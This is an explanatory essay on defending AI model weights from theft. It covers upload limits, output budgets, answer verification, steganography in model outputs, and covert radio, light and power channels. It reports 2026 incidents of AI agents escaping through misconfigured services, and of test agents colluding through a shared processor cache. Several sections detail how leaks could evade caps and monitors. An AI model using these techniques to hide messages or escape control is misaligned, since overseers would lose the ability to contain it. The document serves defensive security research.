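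### Can anyone raise the speed from inside?

The third premise is strong against an attacker limited to software. Data cannot cross a line faster than its slowest component allows, so even an attacker who controls every program in the cluster cannot send data over the line any faster. The premise is weaker where extra links already exist or people can change the equipment.

The speeds of parallel links add up. If each of 1,000 machines in a cluster has its own line of 1,000 bits per second, an attacker who controls all the machines can send a different part of the weights from each, which cuts the time needed to send them all out from 250 years to about three months. The limit therefore has to apply to the cluster's total outgoing traffic. A laboratory that keeps one model in several enclaves likewise needs a limit on their combined traffic, because an attacker inside all of them can send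 a different part of the weights from each.

Some extra links may be in place without anyone using them. Servers often have a second network port for maintenance, and many devices come with a radio. If these are only switched off in software, software can switch them on again. The SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices lets staff either physically remove a machine's wireless capability or disable it, but only removal builds the limit into the hardware. Links can also be left over from construction. Greenblatt would let people and equipment move freely in and out of the data centre until training begins, so somebody would have to trace every cable before the first weights exist.

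A built-in speed limit lasts only as long as the component that imposes it. An insider could swap the component, a supplier could deliver one that is faster than its label says, or a technician could innocently replace a broken part with a newer, faster model. An AI system cannot do any of this by itself, but it might persuade a person to do it.

One defence is to put two slow components in series, one inside and one at the reading station, and have different teams maintain them. Replacing only one would not speed up the line. Buying them from different suppliers would also protect against a single dishonest manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues require two suppliers for the encryption devices on links between sites, but do not require this for the bandwidth cap.

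Built-in limits also make tampering easier to detect. On a fast line with an enforced limit, staff have to distinguish permitted traffic from theft. But if a line built to carry at most 1,000 bits per second shows a reading of 2,000, someone has changed the hardware. Staff can also test the line by sending data as fast as it will go. The NIST rule that Thiergart and colleagues adapt already requires organisations to conduct exfiltration tests, but lets them decide how often.

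The greatest threat to the third premise is probably staff who add a faster line so they can get on with their work. An engineer who needs a 10-gigabyte log file would wait two and a half years for it on a line of 1,000 bits per second. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers may create unintended connections to get round technical problems. In their 2017 guidelines, they considered an unusable container better than one that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something essential to its security.

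A mild version of this conflict came up in the LessWrong discussion, where a former employee of a defence contractor pointed out that staff might want to run many automated tests, or download server logs and analyse them on their own computers. The reply was that staff traffic would probably still be manageable, and that if it were not, heavy users could work in a neighbouring data centre with its own upload limit. Data could move quickly between the two buildings while the limit to the outside world stayed low. Weights might still reach the second building, but the laboratory would control the computers there.

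Thiergart and colleagues similarly keep the systems that need the most data inside the enclave. They require encrypted disks for larger transfers, which also gives staff less reason to install an unofficial cable. But a single large disk can hold several copies of a model's weights, so the people who authorise each transfer matter as much as the cap. The draft requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of whom must hold the highest of its five clearance levels.

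The 2026 breakouts offer little direct evidence about the third premise because none of the known routes involved a link with a built-in limit. Those routes ran through software faults, wrong settings and services that the agents had permission to use. Irregular's mistake is the closest parallel, since people unknowingly left a fast connection in place, and a slow link beside it would have protected nothing.

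## What a limit on bandwidth can keep in

A slow link protects a model's weights only if sending them takes longer than staff need to notice the theft and stop it. The time comes from a short formula:

transfer time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights file. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 560 billion bits, which would take about three and a half years to send over a link of 5,000 bits per second (5 kbit/s). The table applies the formula to this model, to one with a trillion parameters, and to two much smaller things that an attacker might want to send. A megabit (Mbit) is a million bits and a gigabit (Gbit) is a billion.

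| What crosses the link | Size in bits | At 5 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4,096-bit encryption key | 4,096 | 0.8 seconds | 4 thousandths of a second | Far less than a millionth of a second |
| A 2,000-word message | About 96,000 | About 20 seconds | 0.1 seconds | About a millionth of a second |
| Weights with 70 billion parameters | 560 billion | 3.5 years | 6.5 days | 5.6 seconds |
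| Weights with a trillion parameters | 8 trillion | 51 years | 93 days | 80 seconds |

The example of 70 billion parameters at 5 kbit/s comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The survey covers how inspectors could check what a data centre is doing under an international agreement. It argues that they can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because copying a model out at that rate would take years.

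A bandwidth limit does little to keep in an encryption key. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights then needs only a small key to open it. The backup may have been held by a storage provider, outside the slow link. The key would cross that link in under a second, so the laboratory has to keep it in hardware that never releases it.

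How long a transfer needs to take depends on how the laboratory uses the time. If the theft lasts days or weeks, staff can detect it and cut the connection. If it lasts years, the model may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. In September, OpenAI took roughly three hours to notice its escaped agent and stop the training run. Any cap below about 740 Mbit/s would keep a trillion-parameter model from leaving in full within three hours. But that helps only if someone notices the theft, and a thief who stays within the normal pattern of traffic may have months.

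### Why a public service needs a fast link

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses this upper bound to measure compression. At 17 bits per token, a service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out up to 17 trillion bits, about twice the size of the trillion-parameter weights in the table. Spread evenly over the day, that is about 200 Mbit/s. A thief who could use the whole link could move the weights in about 11 hours.

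Estimates for real services are close to this illustration. In *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), Rinberg estimates that OpenAI outputs about one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit on outbound traffic would keep the weights in for about a day. A commenter on the post estimated one to ten terabytes of output per data centre per day, and weights in the same range. Both estimates are rough. The commenter started from published totals that combine input and output tokens, and guessed that a tenth were output.

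A single part of a data centre also needs more bandwidth than a slow link offers. According to MIRI, serving customers from one pod, a group of server racks that work together, takes single-digit gigabits per second. At 5 Gbit/s, a trillion-parameter model could be copied out in 27 minutes, even though MIRI calls rates in this range surprisingly low and they are low for a data-centre network.

A thief cannot simply take over the link, though. When another commenter raised the point, Rinberg agreed that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The thief can still use the gap between normal traffic and the cap, which operators have to leave for busy periods, for as long as nobody investigates. If the cap is twice the average traffic, that gap is enough to move the weights in 11 hours. A tighter cap leaves a smaller gap, but customers then wait longer for answers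 at busy times.

### Smaller files to steal

The formula uses the size of the file that the thief sends, which can be much smaller than the file the laboratory stores. Brown and Mazeika report in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that attackers could shrink weights by up to 16 times with little loss in quality. Developers compress models to run them cheaply, so their compressed versions have to be quick to use. A thief only has to decompress the weights once, so they can accept a method that takes a great deal of computing to undo. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* explains that the thief can then repair the damage by training the recovered model a little further, which costs far less than training one from scratch.

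A sixteenfold reduction would cut the 51 years in the table to about three, the 93 days to six, and the 11 hours on the public link to about 40 minutes. These figures assume that the reduction starts from weights stored at 8 bits per parameter. If it starts from 16 bits, the times would be twice as long.

Stealing part of a model is usually less useful than stealing all of it, because the parts depend on each other. Most models pass each question through a series of layers, and a model with a missing layer produces nonsense until somebody trains a replacement. A thief with nearly all the layers might find it worthwhile to train the rest, so a laboratory should not assume it is safe because the last few per cent of the file has not leaked.

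Sometimes a company's only secret is a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, that it has trained for a public model. Rinberg gives 10 to 200 megabytes as a comfortable range for one adapter, and estimates from the habits of about 20 colleagues that a small team's AI tools send out around 0.7 gigabytes a day. On a link sized for that team, a thief could copy out the adapter in between 20 minutes and 8 hours. Even at 5 kbit/s, it would take less than four days. A bandwidth cap therefore protects such a company only if the adapter changes often, because the thief can already get the public model elsewhere.

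### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone with an account can distil a model without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. A training set of a billion tokens is at most 17 billion bits, about 0.2 per cent of the size of the trillion-parameter weights. A 1 Mbit/s link that would take 93 days to send the weights could send that training set in under five hours. The quality of the copy depends on the questions, the number of answers and the starting model, and a billion tokens may not be enough to reproduce the strongest abilities.

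Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues say that distillation requires entirely different defences. They suggest limiting how many questions each customer can ask, checking the identity of heavy users, and withholding the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, because a copy can learn much more from them than from the finished text. These measures all make distillation slower and more expensive, but none of them stops a patient group with many accounts.

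An intruder inside the data centre could instead train a smaller copy of the model there and send that out. Greenblatt, who proposed the upload limits, thought this would be very hard to hide because it would tie up many chips for a long time. He also doubted that it would be much easier than training a model elsewhere, unless chips had become extremely scarce. He was more concerned about an intruder who uses stolen access to query the model inside the data centre without any monitoring. He thought this was probably considerably less bad than losing the weights, but that it could still cause huge problems. An upload cap would do little to prevent it, because the answers are small enough to fit under almost any limit.

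### Budgets on total output

A rate limit sets how fast data can leave, but a patient thief can still take a whole model if the total is not limited too. An unmonitored 1 Mbit/s link can carry out a trillion-parameter model in 93 days. An operator who sets a budget for total outgoing data and counts every bit can stop the link, or call for an investigation, once the total reaches a tenth of the size of the weights. The count can start again when the laboratory replaces the model with a newly trained one, because pieces of the old weights do not help to complete the new file.

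Such a budget is easy to stay within if only the laboratory's own staff use the model. Suppose 1,000 employees each receive 100,000 tokens a day, more than most people could read. The answers they receive would total at most 1.7 billion bits a day, and would take almost 13 years to equal the size of the trillion-parameter weights. Even a budget of a tenth of the weights would last more than a year. Automated agents can produce far more text than this, so the calculation holds only if most of what they write stays inside. Greenblatt suggests, for example, generating several answers to a question and letting only the best one out.

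The calculation is much less favourable for a public service. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt tried to estimate the figures for GPT-6, which was then years away. He guessed that its weights would take up 100 terabytes, and imagined it writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in all. If compression could reduce each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

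Neither guess looks reliable now. The 2026 estimates put leading models at one to ten terabytes. The same commenter's figures imply that Google's models were generating about 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or eight billion books in eight months. If those books compressed as well as Greenblatt hoped, they would be ten times the size of a one-terabyte model. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because his argument covered only a developer's strongest model and Google's total includes many cheaper ones. Still, he assumed that weights and use would each grow about tenfold with every generation of models, and use seems to have grown faster than weights.

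### Compressing the answers

An operator can also shrink the traffic. In Greenblatt's scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data centre, and a weaker model whose loss the laboratory could accept runs in both that centre and an outer one. The weaker model predicts each token of the strong model's output. Tokens it gives a high probability take almost no bits to send, while unlikely ones take many. The outer data centre uses its copy of the weaker model to decompress the message, then sends the text to the customer. The limit doesn't apply to data entering the inner data centre, so customers can still send long documents.

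Fabien Roger tested the idea for Greenblatt on small models and got below one bit per token. The results improved with larger models, but reaching a tenth of a bit per token seemed unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues later tried several methods on larger models. Real chatbot conversations shrank to 18 per cent of their original size with a general open model as the predictor, and to 9 per cent when the predictor had an adapter trained on the topic of the conversation. The researchers then gave up preserving the exact wording of answers. When they asked the model to restate its answer as briefly as possible and compressed the result, answers to maths and coding problems shrank to about 3 per cent. If a one-terabyte model can be stolen in a day when traffic is one terabyte a day, cutting traffic to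 9 per cent stretches this to 11 days, and cutting it to 3 per cent stretches it to about a month.

A thief can compress the weights, and making them 16 times smaller cuts the time needed to steal them from a month back to two days. Rinberg argues that text is intrinsically more compressible than weights. On these figures the defender still gains, but by a factor of about two rather than thirty, and only for maths and code.

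A more extreme method works like the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the protected data centre tries a problem, then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt, and a large model inside answers them. Only the ten answers, which are ten bits, have to leave the data centre, because the large model's side can run its own copy of the small model to work out the questions. Of the problems that the small model first got wrong and the large one got right, the small model then solved between 23 and 72 per cent on easier benchmarks and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones.

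The small model made much of that gain without the ten bits. When the researchers had it answer its own questions, it recovered 19 per cent on school maths problems, against 23 per cent with the large model's help. On a set of harder competition problems it did slightly better alone, 11 per cent against 7. It seems to have benefited largely from a second look at its work. Rinberg says the method is not ready for production, and an operator would need one of the other methods available for the questions where it fails.

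### Many small leaks

A thief who cannot send one large file can hide small pieces of it in ordinary customer conversations. Hiding a thousand bits in each of a billion conversations a month would move eight trillion bits out of the system in eight months, and no single conversation would look strange.

A cap on the data centre's total traffic limits all these leaks together, because they share the same allowance. If a laboratory's allowance is much smaller than the model's weights, the cap is enough to keep the weights in. A laboratory running a public service with a larger allowance has to find the leaks or make them less useful.

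Greenblatt describes a way to make stolen pieces of a model's weights less useful. A neural network's units have no natural order, so a program can shuffle them along with their connections, which moves the numbers around in the file without changing the model's answers. If the laboratory reshuffles often, a thief who collects the file piece by piece over several months ends up with pieces from different arrangements. The thief then has to undo each shuffle inside the data centre without anyone noticing, or send much more data. Shuffling takes few resources, but it only slows down a thief who controls the machines and knows about it.

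### Checking that the model wrote the answer

An operator has to inspect the content of the answers to find the leaks. Many points in a sentence allow several plausible next words, so an intruder who controls the server can use one word to represent zero and another to represent one. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice who receives it as a customer can recover the bits. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent material. A filter that looks for surprising text will catch raw numbers, but a careful intruder can evade it by choosing unsurprising words.

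Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use a stricter test, which checks whether the model would have produced that exact text. A model picks each token using random numbers that the computer derives from a starting value, the seed, so the same question, weights and seed should give the same answer. The operator logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of them and compares the tokens.

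The two runs rarely match completely. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. In the researchers' experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens could change in this way. The check therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly have produced and flags the others, so the intruder can send very little data. The intruder can send at most two bits at a point where the check would accept four different tokens, and no data where it would accept only one.

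By adding up this room, the researchers could set an upper limit on the leak without guessing how the intruder would encode the data. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, an intruder who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the capacity that the answers would otherwise offer. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The reported false-alarm rate is below one in 100 in the abstract but one in 10,000 in the main text. Even at the lower rate, an operator who checked all of a trillion tokens a day would get up to 100 million false alarms daily.

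Checking an answer takes less computation than writing one, since the trusted server can process the whole answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. The server can also check only a sample of messages. If one message in 100 carries hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such message, although the check still has to recognise the hidden data.

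The guarantee holds only if the log is complete, the intruder cannot predict the sample or choose the seeds, no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages, and the trusted server is free of intruders. That server holds another copy of the weights, which is a risk, but it only needs to send out its verdicts, so the operator can put it behind a link too slow for a public service. Each outgoing answer should also match a customer's question, or an intruder could send as many answers as they liked.

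The check judges single tokens, and the researchers left each operator to decide how many suspicious ones should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 check rates as dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every run of honest traffic. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because this intruder used only tokens that the model ranked highly, and the check rates only low-ranked tokens as dangerous. An operator could not have used this alarm, although the 2025 limit on the size of the leak may still be right.

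Their replacement looks at whole answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of different sizes, then checks for an excess and adds up the evidence from one answer to the next. They set it so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs, is at most 1 per cent. On four open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, it detected the intruder without the seed in all 1,000 simulated runs, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The runs drew repeatedly on a limited set of recorded answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. The 1 per cent limit holds only while customers' questions and the software stay much as they were when the operator measured the honest traffic.

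An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can work out where two tokens are nearly tied and tamper only there. The new method caught such an intruder on one model at 0.026 bits per token and missed one on another model at 0.030. At the missed rate, a system producing a trillion tokens a day would leak the weights of a trillion-parameter model in about nine months, or in under three weeks if the thief had compressed them sixteenfold. The intruder would have to tamper with nearly every answer and collect them all, which Greenblatt expected to be hard to do undetected. The tests also stopped after 250 answers, and a longer one might have caught the leak, unless the tampering stayed within what the method had learned to accept as normal. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that holding leaks to such low rates could delay the theft of a whole model but would not keep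 in small secrets.

### What developers have adopted

The RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, gave laboratories a common scale for these defences. A system at Security Level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. A system at Level 4 can probably stop most ordinary operations by the leading state-backed hackers, and one at Level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. The report recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and harden the interfaces for using the model. It treated physical bandwidth limits as one of the more ambitious measures, needed against the strongest attackers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues place their own check mainly between Levels 3 and 4.

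Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 standard for security and other protections. Like Greenblatt, it reasoned that the size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. When unusual use of bandwidth suggests that someone is copying weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before detection, even for an attacker who had otherwise "significantly compromised" its systems. Setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing the company to learn how data was leaving its internal systems.

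These appear to be enforced limits, which an attacker with enough control over the network could lift. That fits their purpose, since Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 measures lists bandwidth controls among the protections against non-state attackers. The draft SL5 standard puts a physical cap on each enclave and is meant for the attackers that Anthropic's 2025 measures left out.

Anthropic has stayed involved in the research since then. Its employee Keri Warr co-authored the 2025 paper on checking answers, the 2026 paper on compressing them and the paper by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. The acknowledgments in the 2025 paper include Jacob Lagerros, for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, so at least one operator has probably tried it outside a laboratory test.

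## Channels nobody intended

A slow link guarantees a minimum time for a theft only if the data has no other way out. But computers give off radio waves, light, sound and heat, and programs on the same hardware can affect each other. Approved traffic can carry hidden messages, and people walk in and out with disks and spare parts. The slowest route described here carries about a thousand bits a day, while a person with a disk can take a whole model in one trip.

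### Radio, light, sound and power

Software on an isolated computer can use the machine's own emissions to send data to a receiver nearby. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) reviews two decades of research on this, much of it Guri's own at Ben-Gurion University. The channels include radio, magnetic fields, power lines, light, sound, heat and vibration.

The table gives published rates and distances for some of these channels. The figures come from *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), Guri's experiment on computer memory in *RAMBO* (2024), and MIRI's survey of data-centre channels.

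| Source of the signal | Bits per second | Distance | Receiver | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (radio) | 300,000 | Point-blank | Radio receiver | MIRI |
| Memory (radio) | 100,000 | Through 15 cm of concrete | Radio receiver | MIRI |
| Memory (radio) | 1,000 | 3 m | Radio receiver and antenna | Guri, *RAMBO* |
| Memory (radio) | About 100 | 7 m | Radio receiver and antenna | Guri, *RAMBO* |
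| Graphics card (radio) | 100 to 400 | 1 to 7 m | Phone with an FM radio | Park and colleagues |
| USB connection (radio) | 128 | 1 m | Specialised radio receiver | Park and colleagues |
| Hard-disk light | 4,000 | Line of sight | Light sensor (120 bits per second with a phone camera) | Park and colleagues |
| Keyboard light | 3,000 | Line of sight | Light sensor (120 bits per second with a phone camera) | Park and colleagues |
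| Processor's power use | 1,000 | Along the power line | Device on the power line | MIRI |
| Processor's magnetic field | 40 | 1.5 m, through a metal cage | Magnetic sensor | MIRI |
| Purpose-built ultrasound transmitter | 180,000 | 6 m | Purpose-built receiver | MIRI |

The figures come from different laboratories and set-ups, so the ranking is rough. For keyboard lights, for example, Guri gives hundreds of bits per second in his review, while Park and colleagues report 3,000 for a single light. The table omits heat because temperature changes too slowly to carry much data, and MIRI does not try to defend against it.

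Apart from the ultrasound transmitter, these experiments used only parts that ordinary computers already contain. They needed malicious software on the machine before any data could leave it. Park and colleagues state this as a precondition for all such channels, along with a receiver within range and nothing interfering with the signal. Guri met these conditions in the laboratory with three desktop computers and a radio receiver at a measured distance. In a hall full of AI servers, by contrast, thousands of machines emit at once and metal racks stand between most of them and any receiver.

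*Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026) describes a partial exception to the need for software on the target, in which an attacker signals through the brightness of an internet-connected light bulb. The attacker needs only access to the bulb's Wi-Fi network and can get data out without touching the computers that staff are watching. But the bulb can send only data the attacker already has, not data from a machine the attacker cannot reach.

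Opinions differ on whether anyone could use the optical channels at a secure site. *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* calls it very unlikely that a secure computer would be in view of a hostile camera and that both the camera and the computer's flashing lights would go unnoticed. Flashing keyboard lights are easy to notice, but hard-disk lights flicker all day in normal use, and Park and colleagues think a user would not suspect them. Hiding the camera seems harder for the attacker than hiding the signal, at least in a room without windows.

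Getting software in is normally the hardest step in attacking an isolated computer. An AI system may already be past that step, because the laboratory chose to run it and it may be able to write and run its own programs. The system still needs a receiver within a few metres, which means an accomplice or a compromised phone or computer nearby. A model confined to a virtual machine may also lack the hardware control that these channels require. None of the 2026 breakouts described so far involved emissions, and an agent that can find a badly configured network service has little reason to try them.

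At the rates in the table, emissions are a serious threat to small secrets but only a minor threat to model weights. At 1,000 bits per second, sending a 4,096-bit encryption key takes about four seconds, and sending a trillion-parameter model takes about 250 years. The fastest radio channel in the table would take about ten months to send the same model, with a receiver right beside the machine throughout. Several machines sending at once would shorten this if their signals did not interfere with each other.

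Most of the defences are physical. Guri recommends shielding, soundproofing, strict control over who comes near the machines, and separating equipment that handles secrets from equipment that does not. Taking out loudspeakers and other unneeded parts removes some transmitters. According to Park and colleagues, many secure sites allow phones if the camera and Wi-Fi are off. A phone in that state may still pick up radio signals from a graphics card, so a complete ban is safer.

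A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks most radio signals. Slowly changing magnetic fields can pass through it and carry data, at 40 bits per second in the example in the table. Even a good cage has to let some things through, and Park and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a permitted radio system, such as the staff badge reader at the door, if it is connected to the isolated network.

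Detection is less reliable than shielding. Monitoring for suspicious signals produces many false alarms because every nearby computer and screen emits signals too. Malware with enough control over the machine can bypass software that looks for suspicious behaviour, a weakness Guri regards as fundamental.

### Hidden capacity in shared hardware

As described earlier, OpenAI's test agents found that they could signal to each other through a processor's cache. According to Engadget, the company responded by adding monitoring checks that look for models trying to collaborate.

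Channels like this depend on two programs sharing hardware, so they do not by themselves carry data out of a building. They become dangerous when one program can send data outside and the other cannot. For instance, an agent with no network access could pass a message to a program on the same machine whose logs go to staff outside. Running the two on separate machines closes the channel but uses the machines less efficiently. Monitoring wastes less capacity, but it has to detect communication that looks like ordinary computing.

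### Hidden capacity in the permitted link

An intruder can also hide data in traffic that is allowed to leave. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate how much data could be hidden this way in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Like MIRI, they assume that inspectors are checking a data centre under an international agreement. The suspected cheat is the owner, who controls every machine inside. That is about the worst case a laboratory could face from an intruder, so their figures are useful as upper limits.

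One proposed gateway sits on the connection between the data centre and the outside. Data travels over networks in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other details. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. The owner and the inspectors generate these numbers jointly, because if either side chose them alone, it could hide a message in them. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing. It also records a fingerprint of each packet's contents, so that inspectors can later demand the original and check that it matches.

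Three ways to hide data remain after all this:

| Where the data hides | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number and order of packets | 19 bits per hundredth of a second from the number alone, and possibly far more from the order | Fix both the number and the order |
| Wording of the model's answers | 40 million bits per second at worst | Make the model's computations exactly repeatable |
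| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Investigate unusual failure rates, or add fake failures at random |

The first figure is for a connection of 100 billion bits per second. The gateway can release up to 625,000 packets in a hundredth of a second, and choosing how many to fill carries about 19 bits, or roughly 1,900 bits per second. The order of the packets could carry much more, because the owner controls all the connections and can interleave their packets in any order. If every connection sends a fixed number of packets in a fixed order, the owner can signal only through when connections open and close, which carries far less.

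The wording of the answers is by far the largest channel. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an intruder can hide about a tenth of a bit in each token and still evade the check described earlier, in which a trusted server reruns a sample of the model's answers. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes the cluster runs at full capacity and the intruder controls every answer.

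The leak comes from the rounding differences that the check has to tolerate, so exactly repeatable computations would close it. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software intended to make a large model's computations repeatable. According to Cankaya and colleagues, it supposedly slows them very little. The owner would also have to record details such as which questions the chips processed together and which software version they used. Until such methods work reliably, the data hidden in answers exceeds everything else that gets past the gateway by orders of magnitude.

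Even a small number of faked chip failures can carry a message. Chips sometimes fail and cut an answer off in the middle. From failure rates that Meta reported when it trained its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. An owner who fakes failures at that rate can choose where each answer of up to 8,000 tokens stops, which sends about 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,250 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a 4,096-bit key would take a little over three days, and leaking a trillion-parameter model would take more than 17 million years.

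A laboratory with a slow outgoing line has a similar problem on a much smaller scale. If its cluster sends one message an hour and can choose the second at which it leaves, the timing can carry almost 12 bits in addition to the message's contents. A gateway that sends messages of fixed length at fixed times removes this extra capacity. It can't remove hidden meanings in the text, but those count toward the line's built-in limit like everything else.

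The proposed gateway does little to stop hidden messages going in, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave for later work. Because users' questions can contain almost anything, an accomplice outside could send instructions to software inside through the normal interface. The two could then communicate in both directions, even if the hidden channel out is very slow.

### Disks, suppliers and insiders

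Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated network, was carried in on removable media. The worm, which came to light in 2010, attacked industrial control systems and reached a nuclear facility in Iran. Guri notes that it spread by several methods, including infected USB drives. It did its damage inside the facility, so limiting outgoing data would not have prevented it.

An earlier worm, Agent.btz, got into classified US military networks in the same way. After the 2008 incident, the Department of Defense banned flash drives on government computers. The ban shows how seriously the department took this route of infection, and how inconvenient a real air gap is, since drives are the usual way to move files across one.

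In 2021 the security company ESET published a review of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. Guri, citing it, puts the number of such tools at 17 or more. He discusses them all under USB drives but explains how only a few work. Researchers discovered one of these tools, USBCulprit, in 2020. It searches a computer for documents and hides encrypted copies on a USB drive, and the data leaves when somebody plugs the drive into another computer. In 2023 the security companies Check Point and Kaspersky each reported new malware that spreads by USB drive and can reach isolated systems.

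None of the real attacks that Guri describes in his review sent data out by radio, light, sound or heat. The demonstrations of those channels all come from research. A successful attack could have gone unnoticed, though, because an emission leaves no infected drive behind for investigators to find. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describe Cottonmouth, a radio transmitter hidden in USB equipment that let the agency communicate with software on isolated computers. But Cottonmouth added a purpose-built transmitter to the target, which is a much easier way to get a usable signal than relying on a computer's accidental emissions.

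Still, past incidents and the arithmetic are both reasons to defend first against storage media that people carry. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and can hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. An employee who takes an hour to copy the file and walk out with it bypasses the slow line out of the building and moves data at about 2.2 billion bits per second, more than 7,000 times the rate of the fastest radio channel in the table.

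People with legitimate access have repeatedly taken classified material. Snowden reportedly copied classified documents onto portable storage in 2013. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, had been arrested by 2016 for stealing classified material over a long period. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Guri points out that an insider can use their own credentials without raising any alert. Searching people as they leave helps stop them from carrying out drives, and the SL5 draft's rule that two people must approve any operation on the weights makes it harder for one person to obtain the file.

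A supplier can hide a transmitter in the machines before the laboratory switches them on. Such a device can be much better at sending data than an ordinary computer part, so leaks could be worse than the emission figures suggest. MIRI cites experiments in which purpose-built ultrasound equipment sent 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel. At that rate, sending out a trillion-parameter model would take five and a half days. Common consumer devices send millions of bits per second through household power wiring.

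Laboratories can X-ray components and compare them with a known good sample. Electronics makers already do this to find counterfeits, and MIRI notes that the SL5 draft requires it. The method is better at detecting a whole extra device than a change inside a chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Operators also can't patch a tampered chip after installation.

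### Why testing cannot rule a channel out

A test can show that a channel exists and measure how fast it is with a particular sender and receiver. A test that finds nothing doesn't rule a channel out, because a better antenna, a receiver that listens for longer or a trick that nobody has thought of might still work. Lampson also doubted that every channel in a complicated system could be found.

MIRI is more optimistic about the physical routes. Its survey lists them by what carries the signal: electromagnetic waves in air or in solids such as optical fibre, sound in air, solids or cooling water, electric current in power lines or cooling water, and people with physical access. Its author argues that defenders can cover all the routes because a signal can travel in only so many ways, but admits that this is a strong claim and asks readers to find gaps in the list.

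Both positions may be right, because they are about different things. Lampson worried about the endless ways one program can affect another through software. But a signal that leaves a closed room has to pass through the walls, pipes or cables, whatever program produced it, so a defender can limit what passes through them without knowing how the signal began.

A result from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, makes this precise:

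*C* = *W* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the most bits per second a channel can carry, *W* is the width of its frequency range in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal strength to noise strength. The formula holds for any method of encoding, including ones not yet invented. The defender can lower *S* by shielding and raise *N* by adding noise. To hold a channel a billion hertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the signal at the receiver has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. That is demanding, but MIRI reports that some existing enclosures, built to an NSA specification, weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over much of the relevant range.

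The formula never gives exactly zero, however weak the signal. Cankaya and colleagues likewise think that preventing traffic through a gateway from leaking even single bits is "likely futile". A defender can still set a maximum rate and show that leaks stay below it.

### Tolerating a stated rate

The US Department of Defense took this approach in its 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which included guidelines for covert channels in computers that handled classified material. Under these guidelines, a rate above 100 bits per second counted as fast, because some computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed and it made little sense to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as it could print it. A rate below one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. The guidelines also called for a way to log the use of any channel that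 could exceed one bit every ten seconds.

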